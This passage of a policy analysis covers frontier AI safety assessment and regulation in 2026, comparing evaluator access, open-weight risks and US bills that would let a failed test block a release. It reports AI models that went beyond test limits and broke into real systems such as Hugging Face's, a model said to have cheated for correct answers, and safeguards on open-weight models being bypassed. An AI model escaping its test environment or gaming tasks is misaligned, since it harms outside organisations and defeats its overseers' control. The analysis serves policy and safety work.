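The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. No outside expert could spot a badly designed benchmark, and the developer might not be able to either. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), points out that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't see or contest the benchmark used to classify it.

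This objection applies only in part, because under the order's text in the Federal Register, the NSA builds the benchmark jointly with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. But the NSA still helps write the test and then applies it, and everyone it must consult is also in the government.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres work for government agencies under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. They already have security-cleared staff and secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

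The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, since the order gives the government no more than 30 days with a model. The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department would choose the centres, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was flawed. A second opinion would still be better than none, particularly if the centre could record its disagreement.

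### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, and some kinds of access do carry this risk. Charnock and colleagues explain that a person who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. They suggest that evaluators work through a controlled interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, with temporary accounts, records of what each person opened, and confidentiality agreements. Anthropic requires METR's embedded team to keep its work confidential from METR colleagues, including those on other Anthropic projects.

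These measures make leaks less likely but can't prevent them all. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It still reported two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. One proposal reported by Reuters would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also leave fewer evaluators available and give them fewer chances to compare companies.

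Secrecy is hardest to manage in the published report, because the information a company most wants to protect may also be evidence of danger. METR says companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report, but had no editorial control. OpenAI went further with the report on Hugging Face. It removed confidential material and also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions survived (RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters). A rule that permits only specific redactions and lets evaluators object to them publicly would protect most secrets without letting the company rewrite the findings, but readers still couldn't check the missing evidence.

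Security worries grew in 2026 after OpenAI disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for testers (Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*). Charnock and colleagues had mainly considered leaks and deliberate misuse by evaluators. Keeping the model's parameters on the developer's servers helps with those risks, but doesn't stop a model from attacking other computers through the tester's network. Developers can reasonably insist on a secure environment for dangerous cyber tests, but this risk gives them less reason to refuse document reviews or staff interviews.

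Delay is another drawback. Twenty business days is about a month, and the developer's engineers have to help the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single staff member to coordinate the work. They also argue that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh its drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence, since the access companies have volunteered was often much less than the study recommends.

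A longer review can also examine an outdated version of the model, because the developer may keep training it in the meantime. Evaluators could prepare their tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final version. An embedded team would save more time, because it would already know the developer's systems when a new model arrived.

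## Which misuse risks does a check at release miss?

A check at release examines one version of a model on one date. Companies test and use models before that date and keep changing them afterwards. If a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can change the model too. Within months, a cheaper model that falls below the legal thresholds may be able to do the same things.

### Use inside the company

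In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reached real systems outside the test, including those of Hugging Face.

Nobody had told the models to attack these targets, so the incidents were failures of control rather than misuse. But a model that can break into a real organisation during a test could do the same for a dishonest employee, or for a thief who copied its parameters. Testing adds to the danger, because testers want a model that doesn't refuse, has good tools and can sometimes use the live internet. A weaker set-up would be safer but would lead testers to underestimate the model's ability.

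A check tied to release may also never happen, because companies withhold some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, from general release. If a law applied only at release, a company could use such a model internally for years without having to check it.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. Besides sending the state confidential summaries, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively internally. However, the law sets no limit on the risk, and its reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

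In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to running evaluations at set points during development, but the Commission and some legal experts disagree about how far the AI Act itself applies before release.

South Korea requires risk management throughout a system's life, which should include internal use. The UK has no such requirement, and China's 2023 measures don't cover internal use. The White House Accord covers monitoring during training, but only as a voluntary promise.

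### Changes after release

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's main training run.

That further training made GLM-5.3 noticeably better at hacking. Anthropic gave it 100 tasks that involved taking control of a program, and it succeeded at four, while GLM-5.2 failed them all (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Four successes are few, but GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest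 result for an open-weight model. Anyone who relied on a screening of GLM-5.2 would have underestimated a model built from it two months later.

A model can also become more useful to attackers even if nobody retrains it. Attackers can connect it to better tools, make more attempts as prices fall, or give it information that did not exist when its developer tested it, such as newly published security fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the delay between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from the published fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

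The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rule on reassessment. Further training, new tools or more computing power can each require a company that has signed the code to update its assessment. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the updated assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

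Under SB 53, only a "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial, so two companies could treat the same update differently. A company could also release a series of small updates, none substantial on its own, that add up to a large change. The EU's Code limits this problem when a company claims a model is "similarly safe or safer", because the company can't use one lightly assessed update as the reference for the next.

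Review under the US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, so developers don't have to submit updated models. South Korea's duty continues after release, but the law doesn't specify which changes require a new assessment.

### Open-weight models

When a researcher reported a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic was able to switch the model off for everyone. Z.ai can't do that with GLM-5.3 because the model's parameters are published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the parameters permanently removes monitoring, bans and classifiers, and often lets people undo refusal training.

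Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The controls were still weak, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

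Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. The Decoder reports that UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks.

A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters therefore has to test what the model could do after someone tampers with it. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but other open-weight models already performed about as well, according to Zhang.

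Zhang advises defining the attacker before testing, which he considers particularly urgent for these releases. He compared the published policies of twelve developers and found little consistency. Magic, a company that makes coding models, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and some describe no attacker. The major open-weight developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions.

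He divides each of his six attacker characteristics into four or five levels, and uses two examples to show why the details matter. One is a microbiology graduate working alone, who has access to a university laboratory and several months to work, but little money. The other is a five-person criminal group with moderate funds and good technical skills that wants to make money within a week. A developer might describe both as moderately capable, but would need different tests for each.

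The graduate already knows the science, so testers should recruit people with expertise and measure whether the model helps them plan. A trial with novices, like the one Active Site ran in 2025, would reveal little about this danger. The criminals know less about their targets, so testers should measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions. A written profile would also help testers decide how many attempts to allow, how much to spend and whether to retrain the model. Zhang wants developers to settle these choices before they see any results. Zhang also wants an outside body to check that the tests match the profile and to record both in a public registry.

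This would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient attacker afterwards, but nobody has shown that it improves predictions. Some of the levels also rest on indirect evidence. Zhang based the time an attacker might spend on the planning periods of past terrorist plots and on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them.

Attackers can also share their work on open-weight models. One expert can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, and then a beginner only has to download it. A developer that tested the original model with beginners would miss this danger, so testers should use a version without refusals even for an attacker profile with low technical skill.

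### Models below the thresholds

Computation thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous models take a great deal of computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is just over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The model still scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. GPT-4, from 2023, took more than three times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5 and scored 126.

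Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put even that model below California's threshold. The European Commission can individually designate a model that falls below the EU's own computation threshold, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power.

Restricting the most capable models delays access to dangerous abilities but does not prevent it. How long the delay lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which UK AISI and Epoch have both estimated. Epoch's latest estimate for hacking is 6-7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

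| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose a developer could release a closed model to everyone today, but a government restricts it for *R* months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after *L* months, the restriction delays attackers' access by the smaller of *R* and *L*. A 30-day review delays it by about a month. If *L* is four to seven months, a one-year restriction and a permanent one both delay it by four to seven months. Defenders who need three months to fix the flaws that the model reveals would then finish one to four months before attackers can use a similar model.

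The case of Mythos Preview fits this range. Anthropic announced it in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On a test of known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari, a difference that could easily be chance. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The lag stays roughly the same. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.
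- Equal scores mean equal danger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the real lag may be longer.
- Attackers can't steal the restricted model or get past its safeguards, and no other company offers an equivalent closed model sooner. If any of these things happens, the delay is shorter.
- Attackers can afford to run the open-weight model. The largest models need expensive or rented machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

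These estimates are for hacking and general capability, and UK AISI cautions against applying its figure to other dangers. For biological weapons, the gpt-oss result suggests that the lag in knowledge may be short, but an attacker needs more than knowledge.

### Remedies, and the cost of restricting open models

The most direct way to address internal use is to start checks during training. UK AISI now favours controls during development. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, were tested each time its training computation doubled, its developer could strengthen security before the model was finished. Early tests can't replace the final one, though, because the last stage of training can add a lot to a model's capabilities, as it did for GLM-5.3.

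Repeat testing after release is useful even for open-weight models, because testers can warn defenders about new results. Monitoring mainly helps with hosted models. A company that hosts copies of an open-weight model for customers could monitor those too, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer.

Prompt incident reports would help other developers and governments look for the same problem. OpenAI waited about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare incident, which is a large part of a four-to-seven-month lag.

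Better defences would help against both closed and open-weight models. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for attacks that use AI. Even a few months' delay before wider access to a model is useful. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Uren (2026) undervalues such a delay in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. Ament and colleagues' Firefox study suggests that software makers also need to get their fixes to users faster, because publishing a fix can help attackers find the flaw.

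Restricting open-weight models directly would harm research and competition. UK AISI points out that users can run these models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research needs access to a model's parameters. Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost UK AISI about $6 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15. A ban would leave customers more dependent on a few closed developers, including Anthropic, which has warned about GLM-5.3.

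Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both have a point, since open-weight models help defenders who can install fixes quickly but leave slower organisations exposed.

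A developer could reduce these drawbacks by offering a dangerous model through its own servers first and publishing the parameters later. Z.ai waited two weeks between the two steps. A delay of several months would give outside evaluators time to test the model and defenders time to use it, and researchers would still get the parameters eventually. But the developer might lose customers to faster rivals, and a government could impose the delay only on companies within its reach. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models.

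## Which proposals would let a failed assessment stop a release?

Several US federal proposals would let the government block the release of a frontier model after a failed assessment. None had become law by early December 2026. They differ most in how they treat a model whose test results are inconclusive. One would keep the model off the market until a regulator approved it, and another would let the developer release it if the reviewers ran out of time. Others would require the government to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

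### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a programme of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. They consider the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same short name.)

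Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it, even for internal use. Each model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger".

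The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, the standards would become binding in January 2029. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That liability would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than a crime in which the model does what the criminal intended.

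Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing. If officials were unsure about a model, the developer would have to wait for approval, whereas under the SAFE AI Act it could release a model that met the standards unless the secretary decided to block it.

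The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. It also relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version would have these organisations assess a company's practices and its response to the risks it detects. They would therefore work more like auditors than testers, and a bad report would not by itself stop a release.

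The July version let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The word "imminent" makes this power hard to use on test results alone. For example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, but this did not show that anyone was about to misuse the model.

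All three bills would let states keep stronger laws. FRONTIER's July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the revision makes the federal rules a minimum. That minimum could still raise requirements in some states. For example, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarises the July version, counts unauthorised access to a model's parameters as a safety incident, whereas California counts it only if someone is hurt.

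### A deadline for the reviewers, and a draft in the Senate

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models. According to MeriTalk, before first releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would be broader than the one in the June executive order, which covers only hacking.

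The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model.

An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have made testing by the Department of Energy compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have had to take part in the programme before deploying a model, and those who didn't would have faced steep daily fines. Requiring developers to take part in testing is weaker than requiring their models to pass.

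In September 2026, Reuters reported that three senators were drafting a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Their draft would override state AI laws.

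| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | What stops a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Failure to meet the standards, or a block by the commerce secretary | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Requirements for a licence | Lack of approval | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A government order | Survive |
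| American AI Security Act | NSA | The NSA's judgement of cyber and weapons abilities | NSA recommendations the developer hasn't carried out, unless the review is late | No override reported |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | A government order, open to challenge in court | Overridden |

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act resembles MONITOR but would require permission for the company as well as the model. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence" outright. The AI Kill Switch Act of Representatives Ted Lieu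 and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to be able to shut a model down, which would help after a bad release but not prevent one.

### What the companies propose

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess frontier models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department, and no other part of the government, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

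The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of trading away state laws for transparency with little enforcement. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER. Bullock suggested that the draft's shutdown power might be weak because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had some grounds for this worry, since an export-control order had forced it to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June.

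Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stronger approach with an agency modelled on aviation regulation. Aviation authorities certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and can ground it later if a fault appears. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, a change from the draft Anthropic had shown lawmakers six weeks earlier. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

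Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try this itself, but for only 14 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports criticism from AI safety experts, who argue that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and from Casar, who wants a ban.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers have the money and the specialists, so the body could probably update its tests faster than a government department. However, the companies it assessed would also be paying for it. Its findings could stop a release only if the companies agreed to follow them or a law required them to.

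### One model under three systems

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is covered by all these rules. It beats most experts on biology questions, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. A trial could provide better evidence and might take 90 days, including recruitment and analysis, given that the Active Site trial kept volunteers in the laboratory for eight weeks.

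Under voluntary testing, Heron's developer can release the model without waiting for the trial. The government can ask for access and express concern, but the public bears the risk unless the developer chooses to wait.

Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA access on day 0. By day 30 the agency has finished its question sets and its attacks on the safeguards, but the results don't show whether Heron helps novices, so the government extends the review. On day 60 the trial is still running. The NSA can complete its review on the evidence it has and recommend, for example, that only laboratories with verified identities get detailed biology answers. The developer would generally have to comply. If the NSA doesn't finish, the developer may release Heron to the public on day 61, about a month before the trial ends on day 90.

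If the trial then shows strong uplift, the developer can still restrict Heron, unless it has published the parameters. The bill therefore puts the burden of uncertainty on the government, which has 60 days to turn its doubts into recommendations. This deadline gives officials a reason to work quickly, but it may tempt them to issue sweeping recommendations on day 59 to keep the period from running out. A developer could gain by handing over information slowly, unless the regulations started the 60 days only once the NSA had everything it needed.

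Under a licensing scheme, the same evidence on day 60 would keep Heron off the market, because the developer can't release it without approval. The developer has to wait for the trial and may have to pay for it. If the trial is inconclusive, as Active Site's main comparison was, the regulator could tell the developer to run another. A licensing law could prevent an endless wait by specifying what evidence is enough or by approving applications automatically if the regulator misses a deadline, but automatic approval would again allow release by default.

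The better choice depends on how likely the danger is and how much is lost by waiting. Suppose ten models reach day 60 with the same inconclusive results as Heron, and one of them is dangerous. Default release lets out all ten, while licensing delays all ten, including the nine harmless ones. Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing the dangerous model a month early, and *D* the loss from delaying a harmless one by a month. Ignoring any benefit from the dangerous model, waiting is better if *H* is more than nine times *D*. More generally, if *p* is the share of such models that are dangerous, waiting is better if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*.

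*H* may be small for a hosted model that the developer can quickly withdraw. For an open-weight model, *H* includes everything people do with the copies after release. A law could therefore reasonably allow release by default for the hosted model and require approval for the open-weight one. However, existing tests can't give a regulator the values of *p* and *H*.

### The case against a power to block

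The most direct objection is that the tests are too weak to support a decision as serious as stopping a release. This objection is stronger against an outright refusal than against conditions on release, because an official who can't say whether Heron is dangerous may still be able to say that a particular safeguard failed and must be fixed before release.

How far a government review could delay releases would depend largely on staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on a blueprint for federal regulation, points out that such a review can hold back releases only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It suggests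 that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. Gottheimer similarly argues that the NSA should be used because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

A third concern is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology paper that warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, FRONTIER's supporters answer that it covers only developers with large investments in AI research. That limit protects small companies, but a company that grew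 into a serious rival would still face a regulator whose staff had spent years working with the incumbents.

Officials could also misuse the power against a company for political reasons, as Bullock suggested. Court review reduces this danger but can be slow. The Senate draft would let the government act first and the company sue afterwards, whereas Anthropic's proposal would require a judge's order before the government could act. Anthropic's design protects a developer better from a hostile government, but it would work poorly against an open-weight release planned for the next morning unless the judge could act within hours.

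President Trump's main argument is that strict rules could slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei replies that tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful. Export controls might slow the training of new Chinese models, but they would not affect models already published. Continuing to block an American model after open-weight models had caught up would also add little protection. The objection applies less to a block of a month or two, because it would end before most rivals caught up.

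### The case for one

The main argument for a power to block releases, as for screening in general, is that some releases can't be undone. If the law allows action on reasonable suspicion, an official can delay a release without proving how much damage it would do. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft lose much of this advantage because they require an imminent risk.

Supporters also argue that voluntary checks have been tried and have proved inadequate. Jacobs notes that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Amodei, who welcomed the White House Accord, argues that even one company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

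OpenAI's use of embedded assessors is a recent example of a company delivering less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may be true, but OpenAI can still decide when to do so.

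Even good access doesn't give an evaluator any power over the developer. Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy & Technology's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The power to block a release is one such tool. It might also improve testing, because a developer that needed the reviewers' agreement would have a reason to give them better access.

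### Prospects in the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives.

These majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House but not in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, since safety rules are popular with voters of both parties. But Trump can veto it, and in September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding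 a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would currently need 11 Republican senators and 31 more representatives than they have.

The bills are far from that level of support. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, a Republican, co-wrote the first version of FRONTIER but had not signed on to the revision by early December. The two parties also want different things from a federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft that became FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than no law because it would override state laws. Dropping the override makes a bill easier for many Democrats to support, but the technology industry still wants a single national rulebook, and the override is its main reason to accept a bill.

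The Senate draft faces the same problem. Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's timetable or its Commerce Committee, so a version that overrides state laws is now probably less likely. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a special AI panel because it could take work away from their committees.

Wiblin suggests attaching AI rules to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway, which would make them harder for the president to veto. In November, lawmakers were already trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. He also lists measures that might win two-thirds of both chambers on their own, such as better protection of model parameters, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches. None of these would let a failed assessment stop a release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation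 In The New Congress* (2026) also finds bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A veto would be less likely if the president's officials came to support compulsory checks. Kupor, of the Super Intelligence Force, has already spoken in favour of government verification. A Republican White House might accept something like the American AI Security Act more readily than a licence, because the Act assigns the checks to a security agency and limits how long a company has to wait.

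The states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and California's legislature could take up the changes Newsom's experts recommended in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will be in the House by then, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them.
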